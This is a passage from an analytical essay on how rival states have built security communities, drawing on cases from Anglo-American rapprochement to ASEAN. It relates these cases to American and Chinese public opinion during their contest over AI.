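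Within three weeks, on 3 January 1896, the German emperor gave British ministers a more serious worry by sending a telegram to the president of the Transvaal, in southern Africa, congratulating him on defeating a raid from British territory. Britain already faced France and Russia as imperial rivals. On 11 January the cabinet decided to seek a settlement with Washington, though Salisbury was unenthusiastic.

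By November Britain had agreed to arbitrate, on terms it negotiated with the United States rather than with Venezuela. In return, the Americans agreed to respect settlements at least fifty years old. In 1899 the tribunal awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed land. Britain therefore gave up little territory, and its main concession was to give Washington a say in a British border dispute in South America. Kupchan thinks London wanted only to reduce its commitments in the region and did not plan to make the United States a lasting partner.

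Britain made further concessions. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America, leaving the United States free to build and fortify one alone. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the three Americans against his two Canadian colleagues, so part of what Britain gave up for American friendship was land that Canada claimed. The United States gave less in return. The Senate rejected a general arbitration treaty in 1897, but Washington remained friendly to Britain during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when much of Europe sympathized with the Boers.

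Military planning also changed, but faster in Britain than in the United States. In 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, proposed measuring it against the French and Russian fleets but not the American one. Britain cut its squadron in North American waters a few years later, and its last garrisons left the Canadian ports of Halifax and Esquimalt by 1906, the year in which Kupchan ends his case study. American officers were still drafting War Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain, in 1930.

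Trade was important but did not start the reconciliation. Britain bought nearly half of America's exports in the mid-1890s, and this did not prevent the crisis. Economic ties may have shortened it, because British investors sold American shares after Cleveland's message and Wall Street panicked. Kupchan's claim that diplomacy comes first still holds, but existing trade gave powerful people on both sides a reason to welcome the diplomacy.

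### Shared language and culture

Americans and Britons at the time attributed their friendship to "Anglo-Saxon" kinship, and some said that war between them would be fratricide. Britain also formed an alliance with Japan in 1902, but that relationship had ended by 1923. Kupchan attributes the difference between the two relationships partly to race and culture.

Goddard disagreed, arguing in Taliaferro and colleagues that Britain yielded in the Americas because it was in relative decline and faced threats elsewhere. Talk of kinship may have helped ministers win public support for the decision without having caused it. The timing supports her argument. Britain and America already shared a language, a religion and much of their law when they fought in 1812 and when they nearly fought in 1895, so these ties cannot explain why their relations changed in 1896.

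Culture could still have been necessary. Many states have had too many enemies, and culture may have helped decide which enemy Britain approached and how the Americans interpreted the approach. The comparison with Japan is weak evidence for this, though, because the two relationships differed in other ways. Japan became a naval rival in Asia, where Britain had possessions to lose, and the United States pressed Britain to drop its alliance with Japan. Culture and strategy both favored the United States over Japan, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

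The story of kinship placed Anglo-Saxons above other peoples at a time when American law barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. Washington and Beijing could not use this story and would have to find another. Kupchan, as Goddard quotes him, thought an American-Chinese rapprochement "unlikely to occur as easily and extend as fully" as the one with Britain, though he did not think it futile. The Council on Foreign Relations excerpt describes the Anglo-American case as the only peaceful handover between leading powers on record. One case does not establish a rule, and in this one Britain was overtaken by a country it could accept being second to.

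### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are in some ways the closer parallel for rivals in AI, because the technology that worried them had both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. In the 1970s both countries had military governments and nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had not fought since the 1820s, but their armies planned for war with each other, and each country suspected the other might build a bomb.

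Brazil was building the huge Itaipú dam on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina, and had long refused to let the Argentines interfere. The first breakthrough came in October 1979, when Brazil accepted limits on how the dam would operate. The following May, Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, flew to Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Argentina would lend Brazil uranium and supply tubing for reactor fuel, while a Brazilian company would make part of the pressure vessel for an Argentine reactor. The exchanges were small, but they put the two programmes' engineers in touch.

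Argentina and Brazil then began to tell each other about their secret enrichment programmes. In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it had built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and it told Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, before it told the public. His civilian successor, José Sarney, visited the plant in July 1987 at the invitation of Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín. Two months later Sarney told Alfonsín, before announcing it publicly, that Brazil had also learned to enrich uranium, and in April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's plant at Aramar. These tours could not establish how much uranium a plant had produced, but a government that meant to hide a weapons programme would have taken a serious risk by showing its neighbour's experts around.

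Formal inspection came last. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. In December they also agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil joined in 1998, the year Kupchan's account of the case ends.

This process began before democracy returned to either country. Generals ruled both Argentina and Brazil in 1980. Argentina did not have an elected government again until December 1983, and Brazil did not have a civilian one until 1985. The civilian governments sped the process up because they wanted to control their armed forces, whose best argument for secrecy and money was a foreign threat. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force base that people suspected was for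 a nuclear test, which the air force probably would not have done on its own.

Economic crisis also came too late to be the original cause of the rapprochement, since Latin America's debt crisis broke in 1982. It made two costly nuclear programmes harder to afford and gave both governments a reason to seek larger markets. Trade between Argentina and Brazil shrank in the early 1980s, then grew several times over in the 1990s, after they had founded the trade bloc Mercosur with Paraguay and Uruguay in 1991. Kupchan would expect trade to grow after political reconciliation, as it did here.

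Inspections began more than a decade after the dam agreement, so they could not have created the initial trust, but they made it less dependent on particular presidents. The separate effects of democracy, debt and nuclear openness are difficult to weigh because all three overlapped between 1985 and 1991, and we cannot observe how Argentina would have acted with only one of them. The sequence shows only that two dictatorships could begin to reconcile without democracy, growing trade or inspectors.

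Argentina and Brazil were an easier case than the United States and China. Neither had nuclear weapons or worldwide alliances, and they had no territorial dispute comparable to the one over Taiwan. The locations of their enrichment plants were known once the governments had disclosed them, whereas checking an agreement on AI may mean checking software that can be copied. Still, each army had planned mainly for a war against the other, and Brazil's has since turned its attention to the Amazon.

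### Détente without costly concessions

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something that looked similar in the 1970s. In Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement, SALT I, that froze the number of missile launchers. They also signed a statement of principles in which each side promised not to seek advantage at the other's expense. More trade and grain sales followed, and in July 1975 American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

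Kupchan's sequence helps show where détente stalled, though détente is not one of his cases. Neither side had made a concession that a hostile state would have refused. SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads. The treaty on missile defence made deterrence steadier by keeping each side's cities open to attack, so that neither would dare to strike first, but the two countries were still threatening each other.

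The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what they had promised under détente, and each saw its own conduct as normal competition. Brezhnev said openly that détente did not suspend the struggle between social systems, and his government continued to support revolutionary movements abroad. The Americans regarded Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola in 1975 as a breach, though they too had been arming a side there and had worked to push Soviet influence out of Egypt.

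Domestic politics then hindered ties between the societies. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, made normal trade terms conditional on Soviet citizens' right to emigrate. The Soviet government rejected the condition and withdrew from the 1972 trade agreement. Kupchan expects this kind of clash between incompatible social orders, since free emigration threatened a state that relied on keeping people in. Little of the original goodwill remained when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Jimmy Carter then asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II.

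Events a decade later make a useful comparison because they involved the same two states. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. A state planning to invade Western Europe would not have done that. He then let the region's communist governments fall without sending in the army. Fifteen years of arms control had left Western leaders doubtful about Soviet intentions, but they changed their minds within about two years. American power and the Soviet economic crisis helped push Gorbachev to act this way, but that does not make the signal any less clear.

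### NATO and Russia

Major concessions did not secure a lasting peace either. Russia withdrew its last troops from Germany, Latvia and Estonia in August 1994. It signed a cooperation agreement with NATO in 1997, and in 2002 the two formed a joint council in which Russia sat as an equal with the allies. Yet Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and attacked the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

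In his 2010 book, published after the war in Georgia but before the seizure of Crimea, Pouliot traces the trouble between Russia and NATO to a mismatch between how Russian diplomats saw their country and how others treated it. He uses Bourdieu's term "hysteresis" for habits that outlast the circumstances that formed them. Bourdieu's example was Don Quixote, who behaves as a knight in a world that no longer has any. For a short time after 1991, Russian officials largely accepted NATO's view of security, in which democracy and cooperation mattered more than the balance of power, and they expected an equal place in return.

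Around 1994 NATO decided to admit new members to the east and began to use force beyond its own territory. Many Russian officials concluded that NATO had exempted itself from the new rules it had written, and they went back to acting as a great power. NATO officials thought Russia had lost that status along with the Cold War, and they saw its claims to it as out of date. In March 1999, less than two weeks after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined, NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo, and Russia's prime minister turned his plane back over the Atlantic.

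Pouliot's account fits Kupchan's observation that a stronger state feels it owes little for a weak state's concession, because the concession looks forced. Moscow saw giving up its empire as a gift, but many in the West thought it had simply lost. When Britain conceded to the United States in 1896, it had a much larger navy, so nobody could call the concession a collapse.

The account explains Russia's habits of grievance better than its invasions, since it offers little explanation for why Vladimir Putin chose war in 2014 and 2022 when earlier Russian leaders had only complained. Part of the reason is the concentration of power in Moscow. Troitskiy argued in July 2013 that a state's reassurances are fully credible only if outsiders can see how it makes policy. He added that usually no single leader should control foreign policy, though a strongman who proved a lasting commitment to benign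 policies could still belong to a security community. He knew the Kremlin fell short of these standards, but less than eight months before Russian soldiers took over Crimea, he still thought that bringing Russia into the Euro-Atlantic community required "nothing more than political will".

Trade did not save the relationship. In 2021 Germany bought about half its imported gas from Russia, and this gave Moscow a way to threaten it, even though some German politicians had defended the pipelines as a way to make war irrational.

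Troitskiy noticed that Russia and China managed suspicion differently, by agreeing, in effect, not to discuss their doubts about each other in public. He believed they were close to forming a security community. That seems generous, because silence may only keep each side from learning what the other is preparing for. But it did help keep relations calm between two neighbours that share a long border and have a history of fighting over it.

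### How communities decay

Established communities can also break down. Kupchan thinks this happens through the same steps that formed them, in reverse order: leaders revive hostile stories about the other side, the societies grow apart, and military fears return last. He finds that quarrels over social order and culture usually begin the decline. The partnership between China and the Soviet Union in the 1950s, for example, first broke down over ideology.

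Simon Koschut's *Normative Change and Security Community Disintegration* examines the norms that members of a security community share, including common values and habits of acting together and consulting one another. Some members defend these norms and others challenge them. If the challengers win, the community goes through dysfunction, decline and denial before it disintegrates. In 2019 Freie Universität Berlin quoted Koschut as saying that the risks to Western alliances were "very real indeed", although a break had seemed unthinkable a few years earlier.

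A dispute within a security community can look like decay when it isn't. When France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration publicly wondered whether to start treating it as a strategic opponent. According to Troitskiy, the split had little lasting effect. The dispute over Greenland is a harder test because one member of the community wanted another's territory.

Trump refused in January 2025 to rule out using force over Greenland, and the possibility remained open for about a year. That December, Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United States no longer excluded using military force even against allies. In January 2026 the White House said using the military was always an option. Denmark and several other European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland, officially to exercise for Arctic defence, and Trump threatened eight countries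 with tariffs. On 21 January, in Davos, he said he would not use force, and later that day he dropped the tariffs after meeting NATO's secretary general.

No fighting took place, and the United States did not assemble an invasion force. Members of Congress from both parties objected, share prices fell, and European governments prepared to retaliate with tariffs of their own. One would hope to find these restraints between democracies, but Denmark would not have needed them, or a promise from the American president not to attack, if it had dependably expected peace. The community between Denmark and the United States therefore no longer met Deutsch's standard that month. Nobody had reason to doubt the community among most other pairs of members, such as Denmark and Germany or Britain and France. In Koschut's terms, this looks like decline well short of disintegration. It is worrying because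 the challenger governs the country around which the community formed.

### The time it takes

Kupchan examined three successful rapprochements in detail. By his dates, Britain and the United States took eleven years, Argentina and Brazil nineteen, and Norway and Sweden thirty after their union broke up in 1905. The average is twenty years. The figures depend on when one thinks each rapprochement began and ended, but no choice of dates shortens the process to two or three years. A full security community takes longer. Kupchan dates the first real prospect of an Atlantic one to the charter that Roosevelt and Churchill issued in 1941, forty-six years after the Venezuelan crisis, and Sean Shore's dates for the United States and Canada span sixty-nine years.

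The successful pairs also had time to recover from setbacks, such as the Senate's rejection of the arbitration treaty in 1897. The table compares the two lasting peaces with the two failures.

| Pair | Hostility at the start | First concession | Difference in regime | Economic ties | Years taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, 1895–1906 | War scare between two naval powers | Britain accepts American terms for arbitration, 1896 | Small: a constitutional monarchy and a republic | Very close before the crisis | 11 for rapprochement, about 46 before an Atlantic community was in prospect | Lasting peace |
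| Argentina and Brazil, 1979–1998 | Old rivalry, nuclear suspicion, no war since the 1820s | Brazil accepts limits on the Itaipú dam, 1979 | Small: two dictatorships, later two democracies | Modest at first, close after 1991 | 19 | Lasting peace with joint inspection |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1972–1979 | Nuclear confrontation | None that was costly; mutual arms limits, 1972 | Very large | Small, apart from grain | 7 before collapse | Renewed confrontation |
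| NATO and Russia, 1991–2014 | Low, with much distrust left over | Soviet troop cuts, announced in 1988 | Narrower at first, then wider | Large, especially in gas | 23 before cooperation collapsed | Hostility and war in Ukraine |

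## What tolerant identities are and whether they keep the peace

In Kupchan's successful cases, two peoples eventually told a story in which they belonged together. Americans and Chinese would find that hard, since they don't share a language or a religion and their governments rest on opposed principles. More modestly, each people could keep its own identity and stop seeing the other's as a threat.

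### A working definition

Scholars have no agreed name for this attitude. I use "tolerant identity" here to mean a national self-image that accepts a different people and their political order as legitimate and does not depend on opposing them. British identity once did depend on opposing another people. In *Britons* (1992), the historian Linda Colley argued that the English, Scots and Welsh came to see themselves as one nation in the eighteenth century largely because they kept fighting Catholic France. The British still have a national identity, but they no longer need France as an enemy to keep it.

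A collective identity demands more than a tolerant one, because people in different states have to see themselves as one "we". Troitskiy's 2013 article for the Carnegie Endowment describes a common explanation of security communities, in which nations come to share interpretations of history, values and goals. Two countries with tolerant identities could disagree about all of these. A collective identity can even reduce tolerance. INVENT, a European research project on culture, points out that groups often strengthen their cohesion by finding an external enemy or an internal scapegoat. If Americans and Europeans drew closer out of hostility to China, they would become less tolerant even as their collective identity grew.

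Liberal values, such as support for free elections and free speech, are also different from a tolerant identity. A convinced liberal may find a one-party state hard to accept because he thinks every people deserves a vote, while a nationalist with no interest in democracy may be content to let foreigners govern themselves as they like.

General trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, comes closer. The political scientist Eric Uslaner finds that people who hold this belief tend to tolerate immigrants and minorities. But in the World Values Survey of 2005 to 2008, 40 per cent of the people who said that most people can be trusted had little or no trust in people of another nationality. That figure is based on about 15,600 such respondents in 47 countries.

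Finally, tolerance differs from indifference. The political scientist James Gibson defines tolerance as a willingness to put up with disagreeable ideas and groups, which implies that the tolerant person has noticed something to dislike. Few Americans object to how Bhutan governs itself, mainly because they never think about it. Nobody knows how long this indifference would last if Bhutan became a rival.

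### Foreign people and foreign governments

People can accept a foreign nation without accepting its government. When Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany in April 1917, he said that Americans had "no quarrel with the German people" and blamed their rulers. His goodwill towards ordinary Germans did not prevent war, and it helped him present the war as a liberation.

Governments can also accept each other when their peoples have almost no contact. Hardly any Americans had visited China in the twenty years before the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. In it, Richard Nixon's and Mao Zedong's governments acknowledged their essential differences and agreed that countries should respect one another's sovereignty "regardless of their social systems". This kind of acceptance did more than the other to reduce the risk of war.

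Surveys suggest that tolerance of people doesn't readily extend to their politics. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* compared general trust with tolerance in 29 European societies, using the European Values Study of 2008. Trusting people were more accepting of cultural minorities and of people whose behaviour others consider deviant, but not substantially more tolerant of political extremists. A foreign government differs from an extremist at home, who might win power over the respondent, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who are kind to strangers will also tolerate their political beliefs. A possible reason for the result is Uslaner's finding that trusting people also believe in a common core of values. Part of their goodwill may rest on the assumption that strangers are much like themselves, and a rival government that openly rejects their values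 would strain that assumption.

### Tusicisny's study

Most research on security communities concerns leaders, diplomats and soldiers. In *Security Communities and Their Values* (2007), the political scientist Tusicisny studied ordinary people. He used surveys from four regions to compare the values of people inside security communities with those of people outside them. An earlier version, presented in Budapest in 2005, concentrated on Europe. The wider coverage was an improvement because Western Europe became peaceful, democratic and rich at much the same time, which makes the three hard to separate in a European sample.

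He found that people in security communities were more tolerant of out-groups, people they do not regard as their own kind. Trust between individuals was higher only in comprehensive communities, whose members also expect no civil war. Liberal values mattered less than earlier writers had supposed.

The result on trust makes sense because the strangers people meet are mostly fellow citizens. A society where strangers trust each other is less likely to fall into civil war, but its citizens may have no particular view of neighboring countries. If this is right, low general trust in either the United States or China would not rule out peace between them.

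It is less clear what the result on tolerance means for rival states. Surveys usually measure tolerance by showing people a list of groups, such as immigrants or people of another race, and asking which they would not like to have as neighbours. An American might be happy to live next door to a Chinese engineer and still believe that the Chinese Communist Party has no right to govern, and the question would measure only his view of the engineer.

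The number of countries also limits what surveys like these can show. People in one country resemble each other, so a thousand interviews there give less information about differences between countries than a thousand spread around the world. If five per cent of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between countries, a thousand interviews in one country give about as much information for comparing groups of countries as twenty independent ones, since 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) is roughly 20. With only a few security communities to study, one unusual region could account for much of the difference.

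Some of the difference may also come from peace at home. In a passage that Bewick quotes, Tusicisny wrote that a region is not a security community while people there still see large-scale violence as a possible way to change the regime or oppress opponents, however unlikely war between its states may be. Countries that pass this test will tend to have tolerant citizens whatever their foreign relations, because intolerance contributes to civil wars. Nathan would object to separating peace at home from peace abroad. He writes in *Domestic Instability and Security Communities* that violence inside a state inhibits trust and a sense of collective identity between states.

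### The argument from tolerance to peace

Anyone who hopes that tolerance will keep rivals at peace has to defend four claims:

1. People in security communities are more tolerant of out-groups than people elsewhere.
2. Their tolerance helps to cause the peace and is not merely a result of it.
3. People who tolerate foreigners as neighbours will also accept a rival state and its government.
4. Leaders take these attitudes into account when they decide about war, even in a one-party state.

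If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent. The numbers are invented, and peace could come about in other ways, but the example shows that the whole argument can be unlikely to hold even if each claim is likely. Tusicisny's study supports the claim about members' tolerance but provides little evidence on the other three.

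### Whether peace comes first

Alternatively, people may become tolerant after the danger has passed. The political scientist Douglas Gibler developed a theory of this kind in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. He argued that democracy follows peace rather than causing it. A state with a disputed border needs a large army, which its rulers can also use against opponents at home. Its citizens fear losing their land, so they rally behind a strong leader. Once the neighbours settle the border, the army becomes less important and disagreeing with the government becomes less risky. Democracy and tolerance are then easier to sustain.

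The timing mostly supports him. Andrew Owsiak and John Vasquez examined pairs of neighbours that had both become democracies, and found that three quarters of the pairs had settled their border at least 35 years before both were democratic. Psychological research on tolerance also supports him. Territorial conflicts make people more nationalistic and more hostile to out-groups, including groups uninvolved in the conflict, and reduce support for a negotiated compromise. Other kinds of threat have little or no such effect.

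A correlation between conflict and intolerance could still arise because intolerant peoples start more conflicts. Marc Hutchison tried to get around this problem by using rugged terrain, which makes civil conflict more likely and which tolerance cannot change. People in rugged countries are less tolerant, and conflict may be the reason. But this inference holds only if terrain affects tolerance in no other way. Mountains also keep people poor and cut them off from outsiders, which could make them less tolerant even without conflict.

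Gibler's critics accept that borders matter but deny that they explain everything. Two of them, Johann Park and Michael Colaresi, found that the link between democracy and peace remained after they accounted for stable borders. Gibler replied that this held for states without a common border, but that among neighbours the evidence still favoured his theory.

The United States and China have no common border, so Gibler's theory does not apply to them directly. Taiwan is close to a territorial dispute for China but not for the United States, which does not claim the island, so it probably arouses more nationalism in China. The finding that non-territorial threats do less damage to tolerance is mildly encouraging about AI. A race to build better models does not take land from anyone, so by itself it may harden attitudes less than Taiwan does. But nobody has tested whether this holds for a technology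 that people on both sides associate with permanent defeat.

Gibler's theory weakens the claim that tolerance starts a peace, but tolerance could still help to preserve one. Sean Shore's account of the United States and Canada fits this pattern, since the story of the friendly border came after the British garrisons had left. For rivals, this means that governments should probably begin with the quarrel most likely to cause a war, instead of waiting for exchange programmes to make people like each other. (Tolerance has other sources besides peace, among them prosperity.)

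### From neighbours to rival states

Even a sincere dislike of violence may not extend to outsiders. Alex Bellamy, a scholar of international relations, is optimistic that it will. As Koschut (2014) summarizes his argument in *Regional order and peaceful change*, members of a community who grow used to settling disputes peacefully come to see outsiders differently too, and will apply the same habits to them. Two security communities that meet should recognize each other as belonging to the same social order. Bellamy concluded that more such communities would blur the line between insiders and outsiders rather than divide the world into hostile blocs.

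His argument works best when neither community feels threatened by the other. The Atlantic democracies had been at peace among themselves for more than fifty years when some of them invaded Iraq in 2003. Their habits of consultation led them to argue with each other at length and kept the argument peaceful, but did not protect Iraq. Koschut also cites Håkan Wiberg, a peace researcher, who found that security communities grow out of military alliances against common threats. A community that began this way is long used to treating at least one outsider as an enemy.

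Experiments show that citizens of democracies judge foreign states partly by how they are governed. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to support attacking it if they read that it was a democracy. The restraint Americans feel towards other democracies, such as France, therefore does not automatically extend to a one-party state such as China. Respondents were judging the government, as Wilson did, so liking the people who live under it might not have changed their answers.

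### Whether leaders follow the public

Voters in a democracy can punish a leader who starts an unpopular war, but often only afterwards. In early 2003, polls found that about nine in ten Spaniards opposed an invasion of Iraq. Their prime minister, José María Aznar, supported it anyway. His party lost power a year later, in an election held three days after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, and the new government brought Spain's troops home.

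The link is looser in China, where no national election can remove the leadership. The government can also decide which opinions people express in public. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and provided buses. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, they prevented demonstrations. Jessica Chen Weiss studied both episodes in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) and argued that the government lets people march to show that compromise would be politically risky at home, and stops them to show that it wants a settlement.

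Public attitudes therefore still have some influence, but they restrain compromise more than confrontation. Once a government has encouraged anger at a foreign country, it takes a risk if it then backs down. A tolerant public creates no similar risk for a leader who chooses confrontation, since he can censor doubters and use schools and television to change their minds. Tolerance among ordinary Chinese people would therefore make it easier for their leaders to compromise if they wanted to, but it probably could not stop them from going to war. American public opinion has more influence, but the president can order a strike before the public has formed a view.

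For these reasons, officials' attitudes probably matter more than the public's in the short run, especially in China. The public's attitudes matter more over decades, because future officials grow up among the public.

### Whether members need liberal values

Bewick, in his essay for E-International Relations, argues that a security community needs democracy. He observes that all members of the European Union are democracies, as are the countries in Deutsch's American examples, the United States with Canada and with Mexico. He says democracies do not fight each other because doing so would be undemocratic, an explanation that comes close to assuming what he wants to prove.

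Mexico is a counterexample. When Deutsch's group published its book in 1957, one party had governed Mexico since 1929, and it stayed in power until 2000. Its presidents in effect chose their own successors. Yet neither Mexico nor the United States expected a war with the other, and by one account the two had formed a pluralistic security community as the Second World War approached. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949 and remained one until 1974, yet its allies did not fear that it would attack them. The two cases show that a democracy can dependably expect peace from a state with another kind of government, although neither Mexico nor Portugal was a rival of the United States, which limits the comparison with China.

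Tusicisny's finding about liberal values agrees with these examples, but he measured what people believe. Liberal institutions might keep the peace even where few citizens could explain the principles behind them. For example, an independent court can restrain a president who has no liberal convictions.

Democracy may also matter more at a later stage. Owsiak, Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz distinguish the absence of war from a positive peace, in which countries recognize each other, cooperate and make no threats. They find that pairs of states often move to positive peace when a new government takes office, and that democratic states do so more often. A one-party state changes its leaders less often and usually promotes them from within, so it offers fewer chances for this move.

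### Southeast Asia's rule of non-interference

Southeast Asia provides the fullest test. Indonesia and Malaysia fought an undeclared war, Konfrontasi, from 1963 to 1966. The following year they and three neighbours founded ASEAN. Most of its governments, then and since, have been authoritarian. In his chapter of Adler and Barnett's book, Amitav Acharya argued that ASEAN's members built their community on rules of conduct and a growing regional identity, without shared liberal values. Under these rules, members would not use force against each other or interfere in each other's internal affairs, and they would consult privately and decide by consensus. In 1976 they wrote the ban on force and interference into a treaty.

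Brandýs, in *Defining an Individual Security Community*, goes further. He thinks that trust in ASEAN is relatively high precisely because most members are not democracies and leave each other alone on human rights and good governance. For him, coherence among the members matters, whatever their type of regime. He also cites Väyrynen's less flattering description, that "solidarity" within ASEAN has meant accepting that the survival of each regime comes first. Rulers who did not have to fear subversion by their neighbours had one less reason to fear those neighbours' armies. But governments also repressed their own people without any protest from neighbouring states.

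Vietnam is the most useful ASEAN member to compare with China. It is a communist one-party state that invaded Cambodia in December 1978. ASEAN's members campaigned for years against recognizing the government Vietnam installed there. Vietnam withdrew its troops in 1989 and joined ASEAN in 1995, with the Communist Party still in power. A tolerant identity requires governments to accept each other's political systems, and neither side had to give up its own. But Vietnam did have to end its occupation of Cambodia, and it had lost Soviet support by then.

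Even before 2025, scholars disagreed about how much ASEAN had achieved. David Jones and Michael Smith called it an "imitation" community in 2002. Acharya himself wrote in 2001 that ASEAN's prospects had looked better in the early 1990s than later in the decade. During the financial crisis of 1997, member governments mostly followed their own strategies, and in 1999 Laos went to China for help with its collapsing currency. Brandýs concluded in 2012 that ASEAN was a nascent security community, in which war was very unlikely but still imaginable. He noted that members still had territorial disputes and were buying offensive weapons.

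Brandýs also wrote that its members had settled their disputes without violence for more than four decades. That was already wrong, because Thai and Cambodian soldiers had exchanged fire repeatedly between 2008 and 2011 around the Preah Vihear temple. The International Court of Justice had awarded the temple to Cambodia in 1962, but parts of the border remained in dispute.

### Thailand and Cambodia in 2025

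The dispute revived in May 2025, when a Cambodian soldier died in a brief exchange of fire. In June the Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, phoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader and an old friend of her family. She called him "uncle" and described a Thai army commander as an opponent. Hun Sen shared a recording of the call, which soon became public. Many Thais were furious, and her largest coalition partner left the government. The Constitutional Court suspended her on 1 July and later removed her from office. The five days of fighting began on 24 July.

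Public attitudes constrained the Thai leadership here, but they made conciliation harder. A prime minister who tried to calm the dispute through a personal friendship lost her job, partly because voters thought she had been too soft on a foreigner. Ties between elites, which ASEAN had cultivated for decades, broke down quickly under pressure from nationalism and domestic politics.

The fighting ended on 28 July after talks in Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year. Donald Trump had told both governments that he would not make trade deals with them while they fought. The two sides signed a further declaration in October, but Thailand suspended it in November after a landmine injured its soldiers, and heavy fighting resumed in December. ASEAN gave them a place to talk but could not make them keep their agreements, and its rule against interference makes it awkward for members to say who broke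 the truce.

The rules that Acharya described were not enough to prevent fighting between these two members. But the fighting is weak evidence that liberal values are necessary. Thailand had an elected government and Cambodia was close to a one-party state, but neither was trying to change the other's system. They fought over an unsettled border, as Gibler's theory would predict. The rule of non-interference removed one cause of war but did not resolve the territorial dispute.

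### Coexistence or community

Acharya later helped develop a similar idea for the whole world. In 2019 he and Barry Buzan, a theorist of international relations, proposed the term "deep pluralism" for a global society in which wealth, power and cultural and political authority are spread widely among interdependent states. They thought it could take two forms. In contested pluralism, great powers resist the new distribution, treat diversity as a problem and refuse to recognize each other's standing. In consensual pluralism, they tolerate, respect and even value their differences in culture and ideology.

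*The Relevance of Deep Pluralism for China's Foreign Policy* applies the idea to China, urging it to reassure its Asian neighbours and make its relations with the United States less contested. The paper contrasts narrow self-interest with what the scholar Adam Watson called *raison de système*, the belief that states benefit from making the international system work. It suggests that common dangers, including machine intelligence, pandemics and climate change, might encourage that belief, but it expects the great powers to be too inward-looking to do much about them soon.

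Part of the argument rests on a forecast that the world will soon have no superpowers because power is too diffuse for any state to dominate. This may prove right for trade or culture, but it does not yet fit AI, where two countries lead. The paper also says that Americans think everyone should become like them, while Chinese exceptionalism looks inward and stresses what is unique to China. If so, accepting a foreign political system would require a bigger change from the United States than from China. But China does not extend its tolerance to the elected government in Taipei.

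A tolerant identity requires less than consensual pluralism. Americans would have to accept that the Chinese government rules legitimately and stop regarding its fall as a condition of their own safety, without having to value one-party rule as an expression of human diversity. The Chinese leadership would have to believe that Americans had accepted this. The United States has come close to this with Vietnam. In 2013 the two governments declared their respect for each other's political systems, although they had fought a long war within living memory. Vietnam, however, is far weaker than the United States and shares its wariness of China.

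Whether such coexistence amounts to a community depends on what keeps the peace. When Nikita Khrushchev promoted "peaceful coexistence" with the West in the 1950s, he meant that the two systems would compete by every means short of war while both kept their missiles ready, so the peace still rested on deterrence. By Deutsch's standard, coexistence becomes a pluralistic security community, though a loose one, only when people expect it to last even without the missiles. For that, the two sides need a way of settling their worst dispute that both trust, though they don't need to admire each other. If Washington and Beijing accepted each other's political systems, the Chinese leadership would have less reason to fear subversion and Americans less reason to fear a crusade against democracy, but they would still disagree about who should govern Taiwan.

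## How the United States and China see each other in the AI contest

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans and Chinese about warmth, fear and support for cooperation, and rarely about whether they accept each other's political order. Any conclusion about tolerant identities therefore has to be inferred.

### American opinion

Most Americans dislike China, though fewer than three years ago. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,507 adults on 23–29 March 2026, 27 per cent had a favourable opinion of China and 71 per cent an unfavourable one (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). In 2023, only 14 per cent had a favourable opinion. In January 2026, Pew asked 8,512 adults whether, on balance, they thought of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. Ten per cent chose partner, 60 per cent competitor and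 28 per cent enemy (Pew Research Center, 2026). Two years earlier, 42 per cent had chosen enemy.

People can see a competitor as legitimate, as football fans usually see the other team, so these answers are compatible with tolerance. They do not prove tolerance, because the question did not cover the legitimacy of China's government.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found a similar warming in American views of China. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Americans gave China an average of 39 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in 2024. The survey sampled 2,156 adults, according to Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026). It found that 57 per cent supported friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 per cent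 wanted to limit the growth of its power. If China invaded Taiwan, 38 per cent would favour using American troops, down from 52 per cent in 2021. Pew asked 1,168 adults to rate China on a similar scale in mid-September, and *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) describes their feelings as warmer than in 2021 but still cold overall.

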